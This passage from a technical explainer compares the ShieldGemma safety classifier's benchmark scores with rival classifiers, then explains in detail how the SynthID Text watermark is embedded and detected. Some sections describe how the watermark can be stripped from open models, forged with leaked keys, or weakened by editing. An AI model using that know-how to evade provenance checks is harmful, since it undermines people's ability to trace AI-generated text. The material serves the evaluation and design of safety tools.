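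On average, the 27B model leads WildGuard by about 5 points on Google's two datasets but trails it by 24 on the other five. The gap is widest on HarmBench, where every prompt asks for something harmful, so every flag is correct and F1 depends only on recall. The 27B model's F1 of 57.3 means that it caught about 40% of the prompts, while WildGuard caught about 98%.

These comparisons often favor a developer's own model. WildGuard scores 35 points higher than ShieldGemma on WildGuardTest, which WildGuard's developers also created. The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for its own 8B model, but it used the better of the model's two modes for each dataset. Either mode alone averages about 86.

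The same scores appear in later papers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on its own classifier, gives the 27B model an average F1 of 70.0 on prompts and 65.57 on answers, against 85.8 and 81.37 for WildGuard. Lenin and colleagues took the answer scores from the Qwen team and the prompt scores from their own earlier paper, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), whose seven scores for the 27B model are identical to the Qwen team's. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on another competing product, has the same ShieldGemma scores as the Qwen team for answers in 17 languages. Because the papers share so many scores, ShieldGemma's trailing in all four is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

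Two other groups ran ShieldGemma themselves. Calvi and colleagues tested the 9B model at a threshold of 0.5. On English prompts from two multilingual datasets, it had an F1 score of 52.0, compared with 91.4 for both WildGuard and Shieldstral.

Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco ran the only one of these later tests that doesn't come from the maker of a rival. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 classifiers on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and on 5,000 answers to them from four models. They acknowledge a gift from Google, which gives them little reason to judge ShieldGemma harshly. Three large language models voted on the labels, and people stepped in where no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict.

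| F1 in TRACE | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 83.6 |

Model size made more difference here than in Google's tests, with the 2B and 9B models scoring 11 points apart on prompts. Wu and colleagues also found that both ShieldGemma models flagged far too much harmless text. Since 45% of the answers were unsafe, a program that flagged every answer would have scored an F1 of 62, higher than either ShieldGemma model. Scores this low suggest either a serious weakness in the models or a problem with the set-up.

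ShieldGemma does comparatively well in some languages other than English, which is surprising given its mostly English training. In the Qwen team's tests on RTP-LX, a dataset of insults, slurs and other toxic prompts, the 27B model had an average F1 of 61.4 across all languages, compared with 43.9 for WildGuard. ShieldGemma scored 76.1 in English, 71.8 in Spanish and 59.8 in Arabic, while WildGuard scored 93.9 in English, 80.3 in Spanish and 17.3 in Arabic. On chatbot answers in several languages, however, WildGuard scored 63.5 and ShieldGemma 50.4.

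### Why are the results so different?

ShieldGemma's standard policies cover only four kinds of harm, while the prompts in TRACE cover nine, including privacy, cybersecurity and reckless financial advice. ShieldGemma accepts any written policy, but Wu and colleagues probably ran it with the standard ones, because they list it as unable to take custom risk categories. A request for someone's bank details may not violate any of the standard policies, so ShieldGemma could be correct under them to let it through.

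Google avoided this problem on OpenAI Moderation by giving ShieldGemma OpenAI's own definition of each harm. That may help explain why it did so well there.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a test built by competitors, Calvi and colleagues. The classifier has to answer a question about one specific harm, such as identity theft. Half of the examples show that harm and half show a closely related one, so the classifier has to tell the two apart. ShieldGemma 9B scored an F1 of 99.0 on identity theft and 98.4 on health risks, the best of all ten classifiers on both. On privacy violations as a whole it scored 96.7, compared with 93.3 for Shieldstral and 54.4 for WildGuard, which was bound to do badly because it cannot take a policy. The test shows that ShieldGemma can apply policies well outside its training.

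ShieldGemma had an F1 score of 92.6 on genocide and 96.5 on violent threats, but only 37.4 when the question was about "mass violence", the heading that covers both. Deployers who write their own policies should probably keep them specific and test each one.

Narrow policies can't fully explain ShieldGemma's results. They should make a classifier miss harmful text, but in TRACE ShieldGemma's main fault was flagging harmless text. They also don't account well for its low scores on HarmBench and WildGuardTest. Qwen3Guard's loose mode, which applies a more permissive standard, scores about 13 points higher than its strict mode on OpenAI Moderation and 15 points lower on Aegis, the same pattern as ShieldGemma's. Yet the loose mode still scores 98.5 on HarmBench and 85.6 on WildGuardTest, where ShieldGemma scores below 60.

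Google chose the best threshold for each dataset, Calvi and colleagues used 0.5, and the Qwen team's tables give none for ShieldGemma. These differences are unlikely to explain a 24-point gap. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a threshold for each dataset raised their own classifier's average F1 by about three points. For ShieldGemma 2, Google found a difference of only 0.8 points between using the best threshold and using a plain "Yes" or "No" answer. ShieldGemma 1 could be more sensitive to the threshold than either of those models, especially on unfamiliar text. AU-PRC would help settle this because it doesn't depend on a single threshold, but the later comparisons rely on F1.

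A tester who gets the wording or layout of ShieldGemma's prompt wrong will still get a score, but a worse one. Lenin and colleagues noticed that the 9B model's F1 on the answers in PolyGuard, a multilingual dataset, was 46.8 in the Qwen team's report and 31.8 in the Shieldstral paper. The scores of four other classifiers differed by less than 2 points between the two. The two groups used slightly different samples, but that can't explain the gap, since the other classifiers' scores barely changed. They must have run ShieldGemma with a different prompt, policies or threshold.

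Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 labelled examples. Ai2 used 86,759 for WildGuard, the Qwen team used 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, and Mistral AI used 54.1 million. In TRACE, the two classifier families with the smallest known training sets, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 1, were among the weakest. Beyond a certain point, though, more data seems to help little. Qwen3Guard 8B had nearly 14 times as much training data as WildGuard but scored only 2 points higher on prompts.

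The kind of data may matter more. Lenin and colleagues first trained their classifier on 478,532 answers and got an average F1 of 72.8. They then created another 106,043 answers to target its mistakes, pairing each safe answer with an unsafe one to the same prompt. Combining the original model with a copy trained on these pairs raised the average to 83.6, level with Qwen3Guard. Google's training examples were mostly synthetic and concentrated on four harms, which would leave a classifier poorly prepared for the requests in HarmBench.

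Narrow policies and differences in set-up are the explanations with the most direct evidence, and together they could account for a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it. A fairer test would give ShieldGemma each dataset's own definitions, one harm at a time, and report AU-PRC. Until someone runs that test, Google's numbers are best read as what ShieldGemma can do when the policy fits and the threshold is right, and the later numbers as what a developer might get with the default settings.

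### A million prompts

Even a good benchmark score is a poor guide to how many of a filter's flags will be right in use. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 0.5% are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. These figures are not measurements of ShieldGemma. The table compares the service with a test set of the same size in which half the prompts are harmful.

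| | Test set, 50% harmful | Service, 0.5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Right flags | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong flags | 25,000 | 49,750 |
| Precision | 94.1% | 7.4% |
| F1 | 86.5 | 13.6 |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. An F1 of 86.5 would put it among the best in the comparisons above, yet in the service more than 12 of every 13 flags are wrong. The results differ because test sets contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic does. Between 17% and 57% of the items were unsafe in the six sets of answers that Lenin and colleagues used.

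Even if the classifier caught all 5,000 harmful prompts, precision would rise only to 9.1%. For half the flags to be correct at 80% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4%. Deployers can lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more than the 1,000 harmful prompts it already misses.

Assuming a false positive rate of 5% is not especially pessimistic. ShieldGemma 2's rates on the relabelled UnsafeBench images were 4.1% and 11.3%, and PolyGuard 8B, the best classifier on prompts in TRACE, wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe prompts. Everyday traffic may be easier to classify, because test sets often include harmless items that look harmful. But people who deliberately disguise harmful requests make the task harder, and Wu and colleagues found that none of their 18 classifiers performed well on such requests.

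If the service blocks every flagged prompt, it turns away one harmless request in 20. If people review the 53,750 flags at half a minute each, the work takes about 450 hours. A deployer could also send flagged prompts to a larger ShieldGemma model for a second check, but Google trained all three sizes on the same examples, so the models are likely to share many mistakes.

Deployers can easily estimate their own false positive rate when very few prompts are harmful. Nearly all flags are then false, so the share of prompts that the classifier flags is close to the false positive rate. In the example, it flags 5.4% of prompts, and the false positive rate is 5%. Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to find the harmful prompts that the classifier missed.

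## How does SynthID Text put a watermark into writing?

SynthID Text hides its pattern in the choice of words. It adds no invisible characters and does not change the model. It replaces only the last step in generating each token, in which software picks one from the model's candidates. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides the method into three parts: a random seed generator, a sampling algorithm and a scoring function. The first two add the watermark as the model writes, and the third detects it afterwards.

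Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID Text's method, so most of what follows applies to them too.

### How a model picks its next word

In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka (2026) illustrates how software draws the next token with a sentence that begins "The weather today is cold and". The likely next words, with their probabilities, are "grey" (0.50), "overcast" (0.30), "gloomy" (0.15) and "cloudy" (0.05). The software draws one of these words, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

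Developers can adjust the probabilities before the draw. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, and top-k sampling discards all but the k most likely. SynthID Text works with the probabilities that remain after any such adjustment, and it needs at least two possible tokens. If a developer sets the software to always take the most likely token, the text carries no watermark because there is no draw to influence.

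SynthID Text replaces the random number generator used in an ordinary draw with numbers that look random but that anyone with the key can recalculate. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly where players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same to the players, but someone with a record of the moves could later check them against pi.

### A seed from the key and four tokens

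Before each draw, the software puts the watermarking key and the last four tokens through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number is the seed for this step. If each word in Raschka's sentence is one token, the seed comes from the key and "today is cold and". Those words remain in the finished text, so a detector with the key can work out the same seed.

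The seed determines several lists of scores, one for each layer of the tournament that follows. Each list gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, with equal probability. If any of the four preceding tokens changes, all the lists change. "Grey" might score 1 in one sentence and 0 in the next, so the watermark doesn't consistently favour particular words that a reader could learn to spot.

A short window also limits the damage from editing. If someone replaces one token, the new token gets random scores, and so do the next four tokens, because their seeds depend on the replaced one. After that, the window again contains only original tokens and the scores match. A longer window would make each edit affect more tokens, but a shorter one would repeat more often within a text, which also causes problems.

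### A tournament with eight candidates

Tournament sampling, the algorithm that Dathathri and colleagues introduced, draws several candidates and lets their scores decide between them. A tournament with three layers starts with 2³ = 8 candidates, drawn from the model's probabilities, and the same word can appear more than once. Raschka gives the four words these scores:

| Word | Probability | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
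|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In his example, the eight draws produce "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "gloomy" and "cloudy" once each. The software pairs the eight draws at random. The word with the higher score wins each match, and the software breaks ties at random.

| Layer | Match | Scores | Winner |
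|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cloudy, grey | 1, 1 | cloudy (coin toss) |
| 1 | overcast, grey | 0, 1 | grey |
| 1 | gloomy, overcast | 0, 0 | overcast (coin toss) |
| 1 | grey, grey | 1, 1 | grey |
| 2 | cloudy, grey | 0, 0 | grey (coin toss) |
| 2 | overcast, grey | 1, 0 | overcast |
| 3 | grey, overcast | 1, 0 | grey |

The software writes "grey", whose three scores average 0.67. A word chosen without regard to the scores would average 0.5. Chance also affects the result. If "cloudy" had won the coin toss in the second layer, it would have tied with "overcast" in the final. A single word is no evidence of a watermark, but the same slight preference for high scores at every step adds up over a few hundred words.

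Dathathri and colleagues normally use 30 layers. A full tournament of that size would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for every token, but another method gets the same result with much less computation.

### The tournament as a formula

Take a single match between two candidates. Let p(u) be the model's probability for token u, g(u) its score, and G the total probability of all tokens that score 1, which is the sum of p·g over the vocabulary. The probability that the match produces u is then

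q(u) = p(u) × (1 + g(u) − G)

The formula comes from counting the ways u can win. The factor of 2 is there because u can be either the first or the second candidate.

- If u scores 1, it beats any rival that scores 0 (probability 1 − G) and wins half its matches against rivals that score 1 (probability G). That makes 2p(u) × (1 − G + G/2), or p(u) × (2 − G).
- If u scores 0, it can win only by a coin toss against another 0. That makes 2p(u) × (1 − G)/2, or p(u) × (1 − G).

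Suppose the model has written "For breakfast she drinks" and is choosing between tea, coffee and juice, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the first layer, tea and juice score 1, so G is 0.7. In the second layer, coffee and juice score 1.

| Word | Model's probability | Score in layer 1 | After layer 1 | Score in layer 2 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 |
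| coffee | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 × 1.65 = 0.1485 |
| juice | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 × 1.65 = 0.429 |

The winners of the first layer's matches are independent draws from the new probabilities, so the software can apply the formula again with those probabilities in place of p. For the second layer, G is 0.09 + 0.26 = 0.35. Juice scored 1 in both layers, and its probability has more than doubled. After 30 rounds, the software draws one token from the final probabilities.

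Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* that no other shift of the same size gives more probability to the tokens that score 1 than this one does. They measured the size of a shift by its chi-squared distance, the sum of (q − p)²/p over all tokens, which is 0.21 for the first layer in the example. A tournament with 30 layers makes 30 such shifts, each starting from the probabilities the previous layer produced.

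### Averaged over seeds, nothing changes

The first layer cut the probability of coffee sharply, from 0.3 to 0.09, but another seed would have given other scores. The three words can have eight equally likely combinations of scores, and this table shows the words' probabilities after one layer for each.

| Scores of tea, coffee, juice | G | tea | coffee | juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
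| 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The averages are exactly the model's own probabilities. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that this always happens. Each score averages one half, and so does G, because it is a weighted average of scores. The factor 1 + g(u) − G therefore averages 1, which leaves p(u) unchanged on average. Each layer has its own independent scores, so the result holds for any number of layers.

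### Why predictable text carries little watermark

The strength of the watermark depends on how far the winning tokens' scores rise above 0.5. For one layer, this is easy to work out. The two candidates in a match are the same token with probability C, the sum of p² over the vocabulary, which Dathathri and colleagues call the collision probability. If they are the same, the winner's score is an ordinary coin toss and averages 0.5. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates scored 0, which gives an average of 0.75. Together:

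expected score = 0.5C + 0.75(1 − C) = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − C)

For the breakfast drinks, C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the expected score is 0.655. The next table compares this example with more and less predictable cases.

| Next token | C | Expected score in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| One token is certain | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two tokens, at 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.961 | 0.510 |
| Tea, coffee or juice | 0.38 | 0.655 |
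| Ten equally likely tokens | 0.1 | 0.725 |

When only one token is possible, every candidate in the tournament is that token, so the scores make no difference. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code has the same problem wherever a different token would break the program, although its comments leave more freedom. When a chatbot corrects only the punctuation of an essay, nearly all the words remain the writer's own, so only the few corrections can carry the watermark. The homework chatbot would leave a much stronger watermark in a story about a dragon than in a list of capital cities.

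The usual measure of this freedom is entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, proved that a layer's expected score cannot exceed 0.75 − 0.25e^(−H), where H is the entropy. For the drinks, H is about 1.03 and the expected score is 0.655, just below the limit of 0.661.

Entropy also varies between models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can make them even more certain. Text from these models may therefore carry a weaker watermark than text of the same length from other models.

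### Why later layers add less

On average, each layer uses up some of the entropy. In the worked example, the first layer raised C from 0.38 to 0.498, so the expected score in the second layer was only 0.625. A single layer can also lower C, as the second layer did when it brought C down to 0.385. Averaged over all eight combinations of scores, C rises to 0.431 after one layer, and the expected score falls from 0.655 in the first layer to 0.642 in the second.

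Chen and colleagues proved that, on average, neither the entropy nor the expected score can rise from one layer to the next. Feng and colleagues divide the limited entropy between two watermarks in the same text. One is meant to survive editing, and the other breaks when someone edits the text, which reveals tampering.

The last few layers may contribute almost nothing. When Chen and colleagues watermarked text from a Llama model, they detected 88.2% of 250-token passages with 20 layers and 88.4% with 30. With a Mistral model, detection fell from 85.5% at 25 layers to 83.2% at 30. They got better results by weakening each layer, because this left more entropy for later layers. Each weakened layer mixed 80% of the watermarked probabilities with 20% of the previous ones, and with 30 such layers they detected 87.4% of the Mistral passages.

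### Scoring a text

To check a text, the detector splits it into tokens and calculates the seed at each position from the key and the four preceding tokens. It then looks up the scores of the token that is actually there. The simplest scoring function is the average of all these scores:

Score = (sum of g over all tokens and layers) / (m × T)

Here m is the number of layers and T is the number of tokens. The calculation requires the key, the rule for making seeds and the same division into tokens. Detection takes little computation because it doesn't require the language model or the user's prompt.

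With 30 layers, a text of 200 tokens has 6,000 scores. If the text has no watermark, each score is like the toss of a fair coin, so about 3,000 of them should be 1 and the average should be close to 0.5. Each score then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and if the scores are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.5/√6,000, or about 0.0065.

In a normal distribution, 1% of the area lies more than 2.33 standard errors above the mean, so a 1% false positive rate requires a threshold of 0.5 + 2.33 × 0.0065, or about 0.515. A text needs roughly 3,090 ones to count as watermarked, 90 more than expected by chance. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) gives the general threshold as 1/2 + z/(2√(mT)), where z is 2.33 for a 1% rate.

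The average score of a watermarked text should be about (3 − C)/4, where C is now the average collision probability over all its tokens and layers. The detector would catch about half of watermarked texts at the value of C where this score equals the threshold. It would usually miss more predictable text, which has a higher C.

| Length in tokens | Standard error | Threshold for 1% false positives | C at which half are caught |
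|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0129 | 0.530 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.0065 | 0.515 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.0029 | 0.507 | 0.97 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as much text, so a threshold that suits essays would produce far too many false positives on short messages.

The calculation also assumes that each token's scores are independent. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, points out that repetitive writing such as tables and standard phrases breaks this assumption. Suppose a person writes a 50-token notice and pastes it four times. The text has 200 tokens but only the independent evidence of about 50, so the true standard error is 0.0129. At a threshold of 0.515, the false positive rate would be about 12% instead of 1%. The code in Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024) avoids this by leaving out repeated windows. It also leaves out the first four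 tokens, which have no complete window before them.

### Giving some scores more weight

A plain average weights all layers equally, although the later ones contain almost nothing but noise. Omidi and colleagues proved that, with this score, adding layers improves detection at first and then makes it worse. With enough useless layers, the detector would do no better than chance. Dathathri and colleagues therefore also offer a weighted average and a Bayesian score, and used the Bayesian score for most of their experiments.

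The Bayesian score compares how likely each 0 or 1 would be with and without a watermark. In the first layer of the breakfast example, the two candidates differ with probability 0.62, so a 1 has a probability of 0.655 in watermarked text and 0.5 in other text. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.31, which makes a 1 evidence for a watermark. The ratio for a 0 is 0.69, which makes it evidence against one. In a late layer where the candidates differ only 4% of the time, the ratios are 1.02 and 0.98, so either value gives very little evidence.

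The detector multiplies all these ratios and takes into account how common watermarked texts are among those it checks, which gives the probability that the text is watermarked. The detector doesn't have access to the probabilities the model used to generate the text, so it estimates how often candidates differed. It learns to do this from examples of watermarked and ordinary text.

### Different strengths of non-distortion

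A watermark is non-distortionary if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Researchers have used the term for several properties, which Dathathri and colleagues rank by strength. The weakest is single-token non-distortion, which means that the probabilities for a single token, averaged over seeds, are the same as without the watermark. The table of eight combinations shows this property, and tournaments with two candidates per match always have it.

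That is not enough for a whole text, because the same four tokens can recur. Suppose a story contains the same four-word phrase twice, and each time the next word is equally likely to be "day" or "night". Without a watermark, the two choices match half the time. The watermark gives both places the same seed and therefore the same scores. Each word is still equally likely on average, but the two choices match 56% of the time with one layer and well over 90% of the time with 30. In a long response, this can make the model repeat the same phrases over and over.

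Repeated context masking solves this problem. The software keeps a list of the four-token windows it has already used for the watermark. When one comes up again, the software draws the next token in the ordinary way, without a tournament. This gives single-sequence non-distortion, which means any complete response has the same probability as it would without the watermark, averaged over keys. The drawback is that some tokens carry no watermark.

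The software can also keep the list for longer. If it stores the windows from the last K responses, the guarantee covers those K responses taken together. A larger K preserves more variety between responses, but it leaves more tokens unmarked and takes more memory and computing time. Dathathri and colleagues mostly set K to 1, so the software clears the list after every response. In their trial on live Gemini traffic, this setting made no significant difference to users' ratings.

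With K at 1, however, responses to the same prompt become more alike. If 100 pupils ask the homework chatbot for an opening line about a dragon, all the responses start from the same seed and are more likely to use the same words. A teacher who reads them all might notice the similarity, though no single pupil would. Gloaguen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between quality, variety and watermark strength.

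Gumbel sampling, an earlier method, always picks the same token for a given seed and set of probabilities, whereas a tournament's choice is partly random. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID Text kept more variety than Gumbel sampling at the same watermark strength.

### A stronger watermark that distorts

Developers can also give up non-distortion to get a stronger watermark, by having more than two candidates compete in each match. For example, suppose there is one layer and two possible words, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If only the rarer word scores 1, the common word wins only when every candidate is the common word, which has a probability of 0.64 with two candidates and 0.512 with three. If only the common word scores 1, it wins unless every candidate is the rarer word, so its probability is 0.96 with two candidates and 0.992 with three. In the other two cases, the words'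 scores are equal and the common word's probability stays at 0.8.

| Candidates per match | Common word's average probability | Winner's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.776 | 0.62 |

With three candidates, the expected score rises from 0.58 to 0.62, so the detector needs less text. But the rarer word appears 22.4% of the time instead of 20%, averaged over all keys. Such shifts lower the quality of the text when they are repeated at every step and over many layers. Dathathri and colleagues suggest this version for cases where detection matters most, and Google uses the non-distortionary version in Gemini.

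### Speculative sampling

Large services often speed up their models with speculative sampling. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. Every accepted token saves time, so a watermark that caused more rejections would slow the service down.

Dathathri and colleagues propose two ways to combine speculative sampling with a watermark. The first keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow generation. The second, fast version may make the watermark harder to detect, but it guarantees that the large model accepts as many drafted tokens as before if the watermark has single-token non-distortion. They tested the fast version with Gemma 7B as the large model and Gemma 2B drafting three tokens at a time, and the acceptance rate hardly changed. They also designed a Bayesian score to recover some of the lost detectability. A company with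 millions of users would probably choose the fast version, while a school that runs a small model without speculative sampling needs neither.

### Where the watermark sits in a developer's code

Developers who download Gemma can find SynthID Text in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), they need only define the settings and pass them to the function that generates text:

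```python
mark = SynthIDTextWatermarkingConfig(keys=secret_keys, ngram_len=5)

answer = model.generate(**question, do_sample=True,
                        watermarking_config=mark)
```

The first line contains the two required settings. The watermarking key is a list of whole numbers, one for each layer, and Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 random ones. The window setting, ngram_len, is 5 because it counts the token being chosen and the four before it. Larger values make the watermark easier to detect but more fragile under editing. In the second command, do_sample=True turns on random sampling of tokens, which the watermark requires.

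Inside the library, the watermark is one of many "logits processors", small programs that adjust a model's output before the next token is chosen. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* lists it alongside the processors for temperature and top-k sampling. The watermark processor runs after the model has finished its calculation for the next token, so SynthID Text works with other companies' models as well as Gemma.

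Copying the example in that documentation would be a mistake. It has only nine keys, which means nine layers, and the keys are on a public page, so anyone could use them to detect the watermark or put it into other text. For this reason, Hugging Face tells developers to store their settings securely and privately.

Detection takes more work than adding the watermark. Hugging Face says that each set of keys needs its own trained detector and recommends training it on at least 10,000 examples of watermarked and ordinary text. Several models can share one detector if they split text into tokens the same way and the training examples cover all of them. Google DeepMind's code also includes the weighted average, which needs no training, but developers who use it have to work out a threshold for each length of text.

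Google DeepMind published that code so that researchers could reproduce its results, and warns against using it in products. The code's watermark settings are fixed, and its hash function isn't guaranteed to be cryptographically secure. For products, Google DeepMind refers developers to the Transformers version. Developers who run Gemma with other software need a version of the watermark written for that software, and Mullins invited outside programmers to help provide these versions.

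To remove the watermark, a developer deletes watermarking_config=mark from the command. The model then picks tokens as usual, and new text carries no watermark. Unlike a watermark trained into a model, SynthID Text doesn't change the weights, so every downloaded copy of Gemma starts without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models that many different people run.

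## How reliably can the watermark be found, and by whom?

A detector with the right key usually finds the SynthID Text watermark in a few hundred tokens of freely written prose, but it misses much of the text that is short, heavily edited or predictable. In tests at a 1% false positive rate, detectors caught between 39% and 97% of 200-token passages. Only Google can check Gemini's text for the watermark, because it keeps the key private and offers no public detector.

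### What the watermark costs in quality and speed

The largest test of the watermark took place on Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an ordinary one, then analysed about 20 million responses. The rate at which users gave a thumbs-up was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

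Random assignment and real users make this strong evidence that the watermark does not reduce the quality of individual responses. But the rates cover only the responses that users chose to rate, so there were fewer than 20 million judgements. Users also rated one response at a time, so the test could not detect any loss of variety between responses.

Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller test that others can repeat. Gemma 7B answered 3,000 questions from ELI5, a dataset of English questions that require multi-sentence explanations. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and showed no significant preference for either in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

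*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) later reported a slightly less favourable result. It measured perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text, in six languages. SynthID Text shifted the median by 0.46 on average, compared with 1.29 for an older watermark that distorts the model's probabilities by design and 0.05 for the paper's own method. The guarantee that the watermark changes nothing holds on average over all possible keys, but a deployer normally uses just one. The tests used small models, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the shift may well be too small for readers to notice.

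The watermark barely slows the model down. Gemma 7B took 15.527 milliseconds per token without it and 15.615 with a 30-layer watermark, an increase of 0.57%. The extra work stays the same as models grow, so its share of the total shrinks. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a rival watermark, reports the same pattern. A 10-layer version of SynthID Text added 1.1% on a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.4% on one with 27 billion.

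### How much text does a detector need?

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which three open models continued 1,000 web texts with SynthID Text switched on. The models were two from the older OPT family and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of watermarked passages that the better of two established detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%, averaged over the models.

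| | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 41.2% | 55.6% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 97.2% | 97.8% |

Raising the temperature improved detection far more than doubling the length of the text did. This is a problem for the homework chatbot, because developers often choose a low temperature for factual answers.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports detection rates close to those in the upper row. The study tested two open-weight models with the public version of SynthID Text, using the plain average as the score and a separate threshold for each passage length. The detector found the watermark in 39% of passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did barely better than chance on computer code.

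The gap between 39% and 97% probably comes mostly from differences between the models. OPT never had the chat training that tends to make newer models more certain of their next token, so its text has more room for a watermark. If so, the lower figures are the better guide for anyone running a recent chat model, although a more accurate detector than the plain average would raise them somewhat.

Park and colleagues detected the watermark in 99.3% of passages of up to 256 tokens, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic, with a false positive rate of 5%. The detection rates were fairly even, which supports Dathathri and colleagues' finding that SynthID Text works about equally well across languages. At a 5% false positive rate, a school that checked 1,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 50 of them, compared with about 10 at a rate of 1%.

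Google DeepMind has given a much lower minimum length, saying the technique can work on as few as three sentences, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That is perhaps 60 to 80 tokens, which could be enough for inventive prose at a loose detection threshold. But with recall as low as 39% at 200 tokens, detection is unlikely to be reliable on three sentences of a typical chatbot answer.

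A detector can also decline to give a verdict, which is more useful to a teacher, for example, than a wrong one. Dathathri and colleagues tested a version that abstains when the score is close to the threshold, so that it catches 95% of the watermarked texts it judges and wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts. It abstains more often on short texts.

### Is SynthID Text easier to detect than older watermarks?

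Dathathri et al. detected more text marked with SynthID Text than with Gumbel sampling at the same text length, and the advantage was largest at low temperatures. He et al. found the opposite. At a temperature of 0.3 and a length of 200 tokens, they detected 81.5% of passages marked with Gumbel sampling and 41.2% of passages marked with SynthID Text.

The choice of detector probably explains part of this. Dathathri and colleagues used the Bayesian score, while He and colleagues used simpler rules that add up the scores. The two studies also handled repetition differently. Dathathri and colleagues left repeated contexts unmarked under both methods, whereas repeated phrases were common in He and colleagues' low-temperature text. Google's claim that its watermark is easier to detect therefore holds for Google's set-up but may not hold for a developer who uses a simple average.

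He and colleagues also tried to improve detection with classical statistical tests that compare the whole distribution of scores with the one expected by chance. The best of these, a chi-squared test, raised recall at the low temperature from 41.2% to 63.6% at 200 tokens and from 55.6% to 89.6% at 400.

Part of that gain came from repetition, which is common at low temperatures and makes the distribution uneven in a way the test detects. Repetitive text should have this effect with or without a watermark, but He and colleagues measured false positives only on human web texts, where the rate was 1.2%. A developer can't tell from their results how often the test would flag a repetitive form letter or repetitive output from an unwatermarked chatbot.

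### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Because each seed comes from the four preceding tokens, a position in an edited text keeps its original scores only if its token and the four before it survive. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the positions keep their scores, and the scores at the rest become as random as coin tosses. The next table extends this calculation and shows how much longer the text would have to be for the plain average to give equally strong evidence.

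| Tokens replaced | Positions that keep their scores | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 times |
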